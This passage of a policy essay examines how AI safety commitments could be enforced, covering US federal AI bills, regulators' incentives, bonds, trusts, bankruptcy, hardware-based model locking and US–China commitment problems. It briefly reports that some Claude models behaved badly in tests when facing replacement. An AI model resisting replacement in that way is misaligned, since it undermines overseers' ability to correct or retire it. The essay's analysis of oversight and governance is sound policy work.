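The bill also required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The accord carries a similar risk if companies choose their own auditors.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. Anthropic would have some reason to fear this, because an official who can halt any model can use that power against a political opponent as easily as against a dangerous product. Requiring a court order makes such abuse harder, but it also slows the government down when the danger is real. A law could instead allow a short emergency halt and require a court to review it within days.

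The draft would also have overridden California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

By the end of November Amodei was asking for more, and he set out five principles for federal legislation in the second part of his essay. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and govern the overall pace of frontier development. Lotz quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Speed limits and pacing would matter most once AI could automate research. A company would also find them hardest to accept in a detailed bill, so the principles alone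 don't show whether Anthropic would support a strict one.

### The bills before Congress in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates the models | What it would require | Main limitation |
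|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | The government does not test models directly |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Companies undergo evaluation, and the government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |

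The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal version of a pause commitment. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they invest in developing them. The Center could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Because the limits would apply to all covered developers, obeying them would not put a company behind its American competitors.

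The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders. But even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its other measures would not start until July 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If it does, the first trigger could occur while the emergency power was almost the only part of the law in force.

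The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. Only one Republican has signed on to the current version, though Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which a Republican sponsored and which would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. That sponsor has not formally backed the revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place.

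### Governments race too

A national law stops companies in one country from using each other as an excuse for breaking promises, but it doesn't bind companies abroad. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the Trump administration treated AI in 2025 as a race, mainly against China, and believed a hands-off policy would help America win. A government that thinks this way faces the same pressure as a company, and it also controls enforcement.

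Suppose a regulator expects a dangerous model to do harm worth 100 if the company continues. Halting the model would do the country harm worth 40 if the nearest foreign rival is two years behind, but 150 if that rival is two months behind. The regulator enforces the law in the first case and looks for a reason not to in the second, even though the model and the company's breach are the same in both. A more dangerous model may also be more useful for defence, which would make halting it more harmful. The regulator may also rely on the company to estimate how close the rival is.

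Dependence on the companies can weaken enforcement even without a foreign rival. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. On the day of the accord, the government launched an AI tool for public services at an event sponsored by Google, Meta and SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. These facts show that the officials who would have to halt a model had close ties to the companies building it, though they don't prove that donations or contracts bought lenient treatment.

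But danger can also make a government stricter. The administration became more cautious in 2026 as AI models began breaking into other organisations' systems. In August the companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that its key terms were unclear even to people who had discussed it. If officials waived the review for a valuable model, the public might never find out, which makes it less likely that anyone would hold them to account.

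The Straits Times cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Voters may punish a government that ignores a breach they can see, but they are less likely to do so if a foreign rival seems about to pull ahead or if they depend on the model themselves.

### Whether courts, agencies and states are less exposed

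Supporters of legislation reply that a law can assign enforcement to people who do not fear losing the race. Judges do not have to win elections on the state of the economy or plan for a war with China. A court that only has to decide whether a company broke a clear rule also has less room to excuse the breach than a minister who weighs the national interest. This advantage depends on how the law is drafted. If a statute directs judges to weigh the economic harm of stopping a model, as Anthropic's draft did, they face the same economic pressure.

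An independent agency could resist pressure longer than a government department if its leaders had fixed terms. But all the December bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. Formal independence isn't always enough. In 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging misconduct, although the statute allowed dismissal only for cause.

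State officials have less responsibility for national defence than federal officials do, and the White House can't order California's attorney general to drop a case. Yet SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its fines, so one reluctant official can leave a breach unpunished. States also depend on the industry for jobs and taxes, and their politicians have blocked or weakened bills long before any trigger occurred. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The state's governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

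The federal government can also attack state laws directly. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress can override them by statute. Having several enforcers is therefore safer than having one, because a company would have to win over the White House, state officials and the courts to escape punishment altogether. The EU is another enforcer, and it has no stake in protecting American companies. But it can remove a model only from its own market, and a company far enough ahead might decide it could do without European customers for a while.

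## The view that money and assets should be placed out of the promiser's reach in advance

A regulator can fine a company only after a breach, when the company may be bankrupt or too important to punish. With a deposit, the company hands over money when it makes the promise, while it is solvent and wants people to believe it. It gets the money back only if it keeps its word, so nobody has to collect from it after a breach.

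In the first section's example, the trigger lowered both the loss from a breach and the chance of punishment. If a bank had held 100 of the company's money from the start, the loss would have stayed at 100. The chance of punishment could stay high if the bank returned the money only after the company proved that it had paused. But a deposit doesn't reduce the gain from a breach. With a gain of 200 and a 0.8 chance of forfeiture, the deposit would have to be at least 250 to offset the gain.

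Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the problem on a larger scale, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a deposit of this kind a reducible cost, because the state pays at the outset and recovers the money by honouring its commitment. Spending the money permanently works less well, because a state that planned to break its word would pay too, and the money would not affect its choices once it was gone. A deposit gives the state a continuing reason to keep its word, even if voters and allies have stopped caring about its reputation.

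### Why a company ignores harm it could never pay for

An injurer is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such an injurer treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose a firm with assets of 10 has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does harm of 100. Precautions costing 2 would halve that chance. They would prevent expected harm of 5, so society would want the firm to take them. But the firm can lose only 10, so the precautions save it just 0.5 on average, and it doesn't take them.

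The assets a firm needs before precautions are worth buying also depend on the liability rule. If the firm must pay for every accident it causes, it needs at least 40. If it must pay only when it has been careless, 20 is enough, because taking the precautions frees it from liability. A deposit behind a safety promise resembles the second rule, because a company that keeps its promise loses nothing. The deposit can therefore be much smaller than the harm it is meant to prevent, as long as it is larger than the gain from breaking the promise.

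### Five ways to set money aside

| Instrument | Who holds or owes the money | What releases it | Who bears the loss if the firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash escrow | An escrow agent, often a bank, holds the firm's cash | An event named in the agreement, such as an arbitrator's ruling | The deposit covers the loss; the beneficiary bears any excess |
| Trust fund | A trustee holds assets for the beneficiaries | The terms of the trust | The fund covers the loss; the beneficiaries bear any excess, including investment losses |
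| Letter of credit | A bank owes the money | The beneficiary presents the documents that the letter specifies | The bank, unless it took collateral from the firm |
| Surety bond | A surety company owes the money | The beneficiary shows that the firm defaulted | The surety, whose right to reimbursement from the firm may be worthless |
| Insurance | An insurer owes the money | A valid claim for a covered loss | The insurer up to the policy limit, and the victims above it |

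A letter of credit usually pays faster than a surety bond, because the bank checks only the documents, while a surety can dispute whether the firm defaulted. But many letters run for a year at a time, and a bank may decline to renew one as the firm gets into trouble. A carefully drafted letter lets the beneficiary draw the full amount if the bank declines to renew.

Insurance is better suited to accidents than to broken promises. Insurers generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a company that continues training when it should have paused does so on purpose. Insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility saves money by training them badly, whereas without insurance its own $200 million would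 be at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise found that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken them otherwise.

### What bankruptcy does to a promise

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay stops most creditors from suing it or seizing its property. Regulators can generally still enforce safety rules, but they can't simply collect a fine.

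With the court's approval, the company can also reject contracts under which both sides still have substantial duties. Rejection counts as a breach, but the other side normally gets only a claim for money, which ranks alongside the claims of other unsecured creditors. If a foundation had paid an AI company to accept a binding duty to pause, the foundation might recover only a small fraction of its claim, and the company might never pause. A pledge in a company's safety policy may not be a contract, so the people who relied on it might have no claim.

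A company also can't easily get around this with a clause that takes effect on bankruptcy. Courts generally refuse to enforce terms that end a contract or take the company's property because it has become insolvent, though some financial contracts are exempt. They would probably not enforce a promise that "our models pass to a charity if we go bankrupt".

A company that funds its promise only when the trigger looks close may have the transfer undone too. A bankruptcy trustee can often recover payments that an insolvent company made on old debts in the 90 days before it filed, or within a year if the recipient was an insider. The trustee can also recover transfers from the previous two years if the company was insolvent and received too little in return, and state law often allows recovery of older transfers.

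Assets that a third party has properly held for years are much safer. Suppose a company fails with assets of $200 million. Lenders with security over those assets take $150 million, and the remaining creditors, who are owed $850 million, share the other $50 million. One of them, a safety foundation owed $50 million, would receive about $3 million. If a trustee already held $50 million for the foundation, the foundation could collect all of it.

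The company must have given up control of the money. If it could withdraw the money at any time, a court might decide that the money still belonged to it. Creditors also inherit the company's right to recover a deposit it hasn't forfeited, so they have a reason to argue that the company kept its promise.

### How large a bond would have to be

A bond securing a promise to pause would need to exceed the value of not pausing. Anthropic's finances give a sense of the scale. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company's annualised revenue, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts its value at $1.5 trillion at its IPO in November.

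Suppose a company of that size must delay its next model by three months. Its existing models still sell, but the new one would have raised revenue by half. Three months' revenue is about $20 billion, so the delay costs about $10 billion in sales, or about $5 billion in profit if half of that is profit. The company may also permanently lose customers to rivals. If that loss is 1% of the company's value, or $15 billion, the total gain from breaking the promise is $20 billion. Dividing the gain by the chance of forfeiture gives the smallest bond that would deter a breach.

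| Lasting loss from the delay | Gain from breaking the promise | Bond needed if forfeiture is 80% likely | Bond needed if forfeiture is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $6 billion | $17 billion |
| 1% of the company's value | $20 billion | $25 billion | $67 billion |
| 5% | $80 billion | $100 billion | $267 billion |
| 20% | $305 billion | $381 billion | $1,017 billion |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October. Anthropic then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising another $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), so it could afford the $25 billion bond. If it could otherwise have earned five percentage points more on that money, the bond would cost it $1.25 billion a year. A $100 billion bond would tie up nearly half its cash, and if three months could cost it a fifth of its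 value, it could not post a large enough bond in cash.

The size of the necessary bond depends as much on the chance of forfeiture as on the size of the company. An independent judge who raises that chance from 30% to 80% cuts the necessary bond by more than half. But a larger bond, like a heavier duty, gives the company more reason to decide that the trigger hasn't occurred.

A regulator that could keep the forfeited money might find breaches too readily, while a government that wanted the company to continue might waive the penalty. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models an arrangement in which a company that deploys an AI agent posts a bond and loses it if someone verifies that the agent did harm. The bond is destroyed, so no one profits from declaring a breach. To persuade companies to join, the scheme limits their liability to the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits,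 so victims could go partly uncompensated if the harm exceeds the bond.

### Shares that lose value with the company

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already holds shares in the company, but they have no monetary value to forfeit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares elect a majority of the board but have no economic rights. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

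The founders could instead place ordinary shares in trust and agree to lose them if the company broke its promise. A 2% stake would be worth $30 billion at the November valuation. If a new model tripled the company's value, the stake would be worth $90 billion, so the penalty would grow along with the temptation to break the promise. The loss would also fall on people who make that decision.

If the company went bankrupt, however, the deposited shares would probably be worthless. Cash would keep its value in a bankruptcy, but it wouldn't grow with the company in a boom. A company that might either fail or boom would therefore need to deposit both.

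### Model weights and signing keys

A company can't spend money it has deposited, but it can keep using a model after depositing a copy of the weights. Custody of the weights restrains the company only if nobody can run the model without the custodian's help.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one way to do this, called model locking. AI chips encrypt the model's weights during training, and an oversight body holds the key. Researchers can train and test the model but can't deploy it elsewhere until the body releases the key. Like a ban on sales, model locking doesn't prevent misuse inside the company.

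Controls on training would take effect earlier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys designs in which a large training run starts only after every required party has signed it cryptographically. In another design, each chip needs a licence that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip slows down or stops when the licence expires. A regulator who is afraid to act would therefore stop the work by letting the licence expire, whereas an enforcer who is afraid to impose a fine lets the company continue.

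This hardware isn't ready to withstand a determined government with physical access to the chips. Cloud companies already sell systems that verify what a chip is running, and these are getting closer to that standard but still fall well short of it.

The weights are also hard to guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that security against the strongest states could take many years, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and distribute the model. Every custodian that holds a full copy gives thieves another target. A custodian that holds only a key is safer, provided the company has no unencrypted copy hidden elsewhere.

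### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

One existing promise shows how little attention companies have paid to the possibility of their own failure. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company releases publicly or uses significantly internally "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic's reasons were that researchers still have much to learn from old models, some users value them, the models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired, and some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. It called preservation a "small and low-cost first step". Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process.

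Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights lasts only as long as the company, and the announcement names no custodian, fund or successor to take over the weights after that. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the weights would be among its most valuable property, and creditors would want to sell them. The promise wouldn't bind a buyer, who could keep the newest model and delete the rest.

Even while Anthropic is solvent, the promise depends on a document that the company can change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, found that Anthropic had removed an earlier commitment to delete weights in certain circumstances and did not mention the removal in the announcement.

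The preservation promise would be fairly cheap to cover. Anthropic could give an archive an encrypted copy of each retired model and put money in trust to pay for storage. If storage and security cost $1 million a year and the fund earned 4% after inflation, $25 million would last indefinitely. Weights can be copied, so the archive wouldn't need the only copy, which makes this promise easier to cover. Protecting dangerous models from theft for decades would be much harder than paying for storage.

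### Pressure on the amount and on the custodian

Patell and Guest doubt that even a very large deposit would restrain a state that stood to gain overwhelming power. If AI also made the economy grow enormously, a sum that looks huge today might become trivial. The same could happen to a company's bond if it were fixed in dollars. Regulators could require the company to add money as it grew, but near the trigger they would again be demanding money from a company that had become hard to control. Even without such rapid growth, regulators have often set clean-up bonds for mines too low.

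The rules for returning the money are also hard to set. If the holder returns it too early, the company can then break its promise. If the company believes it will never get the money back, it has nothing left to lose by breaking the promise. One solution is to return part of the deposit for each month of the pause, so that the amount at risk falls along with the remaining gain from resuming.

Custodians can also give in to pressure. A bank may want the company's other business, and a government can order a custodian on its territory to release a key. Suppose there are five keyholders and any three can unlock a model. If each has an independent 30% chance of giving in, the chance that at least three do is only about 16%. But if one frightened government controls them all, five keyholders are hardly safer than one. Spreading the keyholders across countries reduces this risk, but gives more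 governments a chance to steal a key or block a legitimate release.

### Whether large AI developers are judgment-proof

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay an unexpected liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He considered it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be judgment-proof at that level, but "entirely plausible" that many startups would be. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little cash relative to such a bill but might be able to raise more. The result surprised Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem.

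His figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. It is now worth 25 times as much, and $20 billion is about 15% of the cash it had in October. A liability of that size is now unlikely to make the largest developers insolvent and force them to break their promises.

But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and an AI catastrophe could do far more damage. A company's market value is a poor guide to what it could pay after a catastrophe, since investors may refuse to buy its shares. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, with about $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026. It must make some of those payments even if it uses less computing power than it ordered. A disaster that stopped its sales would leave it with large bills as well as claims from victims. Insolvency remains a threat to safety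 promises at smaller developers, and at large ones after an extreme accident or a collapse of the AI boom.

Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' behaviour more than limited assets do. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. That is a good argument against relying on a reserve, which a company keeps no matter how recklessly it behaves. It is a weaker argument against a bond that the company forfeits by refusing to pause, although executives who believe the winner of the race will shape humanity's future might still give up the bond.

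Trout would instead require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer. That insurer could require the same minimum precautions of every developer, as a law could. But it would depend on a handful of clients for its income, so it might hesitate to refuse cover to the one with the most valuable model.

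## The view that agreements last only while they serve each side

Bonds, trusts and insurance policies work because a court can make a bank or trustee hand over the money. No court can do that to the United States or China. Many scholars of international relations therefore think that a promise between rival states lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that neither side would gain by breaking it. Matched promises between companies also rely on the threat of retaliation, but companies can ask a government to step in. Rival states have no higher authority to turn to, so an agreement that serves both sides today may end when one of them becomes much stronger.

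### Why a rising state's promise is hard to believe

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was that they can't commit to keeping it. Suppose a state expects to grow stronger and promises its rival generous terms afterwards. Once it is stronger, it can demand more and threaten war if the rival refuses. Both sides can foresee this, so the rival may attack while it still has the advantage. Even if the promise was sincere, the stronger state's leaders will have no reason to settle for less than they could win.

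Fearon found the same difficulty where striking first brings a large advantage, and where states bargain over something that affects their future strength, such as strategic territory. Advanced computer chips fit the last case well, because a country that lets a rival buy them may face a stronger rival in the next negotiation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains all three cases.

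### Powell's condition, with 100 to divide

Let B be the total value of what two sides have to divide, now and in the future. M₁ is what the rising side could secure by fighting, and M₂ is what the declining side could secure. As before, δ is the value today of one unit next year. Agreement fails if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side measures how much stronger the rising side grows from this year to the next. The right-hand side is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

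Suppose B is 100, of which 5 arrives this year and 95 later, so δ is 0.95. A war would destroy a fifth of the total and give the remaining 80 to the winner. If the rising side has a 30% chance of winning now, fighting is worth 24 to it and 56 to its rival. Both sides would prefer any peace that gave the rival between 56 and 76.

But suppose the rising side's chance of winning will be 60% from next year. It could then get 48% of everything still to come by fighting, so it would accept no less. Even if the rival takes all 5 this year, it can expect at most 52% of the remaining 95, for a total of 54.4. The rival would get 56 by fighting now, so it fights. In the formula, the shift is 21.6 and the saving from peace is only 20.

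| Rising side's chance of winning a war | Rival's gain from fighting now | Most the rival can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% now, 50% from next year | 56 | 62 | Agreement is possible |
| 30% now, 60% from next year | 56 | 54.4 | The rival fights |
| 30% now, 45% next year, 60% after that | 56 | 56.7 | Agreement is just possible |

In the last row, the rising side takes a year longer to become as strong as it does in the row above. In the second year it is still weak enough to give its rival everything that arrives, which is just enough to keep the peace.

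Both sides in this example know the odds and hide nothing, so better inspection would not save the agreement. Powell chose this assumption because he thinks uncertainty explains some wars badly. In 1939, for instance, Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it became more certain of what he wanted. Powell also considers prizes that nobody can split, which is how some people see the race to build superintelligence. Two states could still draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as a war but none of the destruction, and both would be better off. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

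Powell's cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, and some large shifts in power have passed peacefully. For example, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before losing its nuclear monopoly in 1949. The formula allows for this, because no shift is large enough to make fighting worthwhile if a war would destroy at least half of what is at stake, as a war between nuclear powers probably would. But leaving an agreement to slow AI, or sabotaging a rival's data centres, would do much less damage than a nuclear war, so a much smaller shift could end such an agreement.

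### Automated research as a shift in power

A state whose companies automated AI research first might gain strength faster than any rival could respond. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this possibility and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant as one state approaches superintelligence. If the United States reached it first, China would have to rely on an American promise not to exploit the lead. Patell and Guest propose a large deposit to make that promise believable.

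The problem is more serious the faster better AI turns into military or economic power. If this takes ten years, the two countries have time to renegotiate, but if it takes months, the event that would trigger a joint pause would also give the leading country a reason to refuse one. Each side will act on its own estimate, so a mistaken belief that AI will soon be decisive could also break an agreement.

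Powell's reasoning also applies within a country. A government that expects an AI company to outgrow it can expect worse terms later, so it has a reason to impose limits early, even if the company's current model is harmless.

### What a good record of compliance can prove

Defenders of treaties reply that states mostly keep their promises without anyone having to punish them. Downs and colleagues showed that shallow treaties, which require little of states, can produce the same record. They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but those in her district may have switched to easier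 music.

States tend to choose treaties they can comply with, much as orchestras choose music they can play. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth against what the states would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggest estimating it from the situation when the states signed, or from the trend before then.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best-known members of what their critics call the managerial school, think deliberate defiance of a treaty is unusual. They trace most breaches to ambiguous wording, to governments that lack the capacity to comply, and to social or economic changes that governments can't control. They would respond with technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency. They also warn that punishment can set off a long series of retaliations that does more harm than the original breach.

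Two cases from the AI industry offer some support for this reply. OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording when the Midas Project accused it of breaking California's law. Anthropic said that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards its old policy required, which is a problem of capacity. Clearer terms would help in the first case, and shared security research would help in the second.

But uncontrollable economic change, the third cause on the managerial list, can look much like a trigger. If a new model suddenly makes states give up far more by holding back, technical advice won't change that. Transparency would still help, because a state gains less from a breach that it expects others to discover quickly. Downs and colleagues find very little evidence of deep treaties succeeding without punishment, though they don't claim to have proved that such treaties fail without it.

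### What the view recommends

If large, fast shifts break agreements, the obvious remedy is to slow the shifts. Limiting how quickly AI can improve itself would do this directly. The limits would need to start before either side was close to automating its research, because a country about to gain a decisive lead would have to give up much more to accept them.

The side that expects to gain can also compensate the other. As the example of dividing 100 shows, it should do so early, because a promise of later compensation is as hard to believe as a promise of restraint. The leading country could offer its rival computing power or a share in the resulting technology. It might be reluctant because either could help the rival catch up, although a smaller gap would also give the rival less to fear.

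Small reciprocal steps reduce the gain from any single breach. Suppose a state could gain 60 by cheating on a whole agreement at once, and would lose future cooperation worth 20. If the two sides instead carry out the agreement in twelve equal steps, and each stops when the other does, cheating on one step gains only 5. This works only while the steps stay small, because one breakthrough could be worth more than all the cooperation still to come.

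States can also start with limits whose violation would not decide the contest. Amodei's proposals for international agreement roughly follow this order. ABC News reports that he considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Getting rivals to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Secretly breaking the ban on biological weapons would be dangerous but would not give a country a lead in AI research, while secretly breaking the speed limit might.

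Amodei's claim that a speed limit would sacrifice little strategic advantage holds if both the United States and China comply. Suppose the United States leads China by 60 units of capability and both normally advance by 10 a month. If both slow to 4 a month, the lead stays at 60, and China needs 15 months instead of six to reach today's American level.

If China secretly continued at 10 a month while the United States kept to 4, it would catch up in ten months and be 18 ahead three months later. If China's pace started at 10 and doubled every three months, as automated research might allow, it would catch up within six months and be 114 ahead after nine. If the United States secretly continued while China kept to 4, it would gain at the same rates, extending its existing lead.

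Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. But a few hidden missiles would not have stopped the other side from retaliating, so neither side had to catch every breach immediately. A hidden advantage in AI research can grow, so Amodei's claim depends on how soon each side would notice the other cheating.

### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

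In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the US and China planned their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Negotiators held the talks later that month, alongside trade consultations. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. What followed in November was mostly spoken.

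| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | A dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Written, by both governments |
| 26 September | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Written, by both governments |
| 10 November | The dialogue will cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment | Said by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary |
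| 19 November | Xi urges the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposes global rules | Said at the summit in Shenzhen |
| 20 November | Humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI | Said by Bessent on television |

The American and Chinese written texts match closely. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which schedules the next exchange "by November 2026". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), schedules it "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the term AI.

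Neither text limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that, as of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These promises are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, so keeping them will provide little evidence of whether either country would accept a speed limit.

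Someone who thinks agreements must serve both sides might still call a communication channel a sensible start. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping it voluntary and narrow, with no enforceable commitments and no advantage for either country over the other. It would cover shared dangers such as theft by outsiders or loss of control, and officials would use it routinely so that it worked in an emergency. Each country would benefit from hearing about the other's accidents.

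Even this channel can be weakened by the events that should trigger its use. If a country lost control of its most advanced model, warning its rival of the danger would also reveal how far its research had advanced and where its security had failed. It might therefore stay silent about the incident its rival most needs to know about. Routine contact can help a little by making an unusual silence easier to notice.

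The military understanding would restrict more than the channel does, but neither government included it in the written statements after the Shenzhen talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he said American companies needed to keep their technological lead. That week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

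An army loses little in peacetime by waiting for a person to approve each strike, but waiting could lose it a war against an enemy whose weapons decide in seconds. In such a war, neither side could easily tell whether the other was still waiting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least put the promise in writing.

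## Do promises between states fail because breaches are hidden or because no one punishes them?

Neither the United States nor China has said how it would find out if the other stopped requiring people to approve military strikes. Better verification is the remedy if promises between states mostly fail because breaches stay hidden, but it will change little if governments see the breaches and tolerate them.

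Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Iklé later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The earlier test, q × L ≥ g, combines detection and punishment in one chance, q. To separate them, let d be the chance that someone detects a breach and r the chance that someone punishes it once it is detected. A state then keeps its promise when

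d × r × L ≥ g

Suppose the penalty for a breach, L, is 100 and the gain from cheating, g, is 20. If a state's rivals detect 90% of breaches but punish 10% of those, the expected penalty is 9, so the state cheats. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty to 10, and the state would still cheat. If its rivals detect 10% of breaches but punish 90% of those, the expected penalty is again 9, but perfect detection would raise it to 90 and the state would keep its promise.

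The response also has to leave the cheat worse off than before it cheated. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recalls Iklé's distinction between measures that restore the earlier military balance and measures that punish. Suppose a state gains 10 if its cheating goes unnoticed, and its rival merely cancels the gain if it notices. Even with a 95% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.5 on average. A net penalty of just over 0.5 would deter it. If the chance of detection were 50%, the penalty would have to exceed 10, and at 10% it would have to exceed 90. Good detection is therefore very valuable once someone is willing to punish.

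Iklé doubted that the injured country would be willing to punish a breach. Doing so would mean spending more on arms and risking a faster arms race, and it could jeopardise the country's other policies. He also thought the public forgot breaches too quickly to keep up the pressure.

### How often states keep their alliances

Military alliances provide the broadest evidence, because scholars have compared two centuries of them with the wars that triggered their obligations. They also help to separate the two explanations. Other states can easily see when an ally stays out of a war, so verification could have done little to save the alliances that states broke.

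Statistical studies from the 1980s found that states honoured only about a quarter of their alliances in wartime. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) put the share at 74.5% for wars between 1816 and 1944. The earlier studies measured whether allies joined the war, while Leeds and colleagues measured whether they did what they had promised. A state that promises only neutrality keeps its word by staying out, and a promise to fight one particular enemy doesn't apply to a war with another.

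In 2018 Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used much the same approach but included wars up to 2003, and the share fell to 50%. Storm's 2023 report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives enough of their figures to work out the counts for alliances that include a promise of defence.

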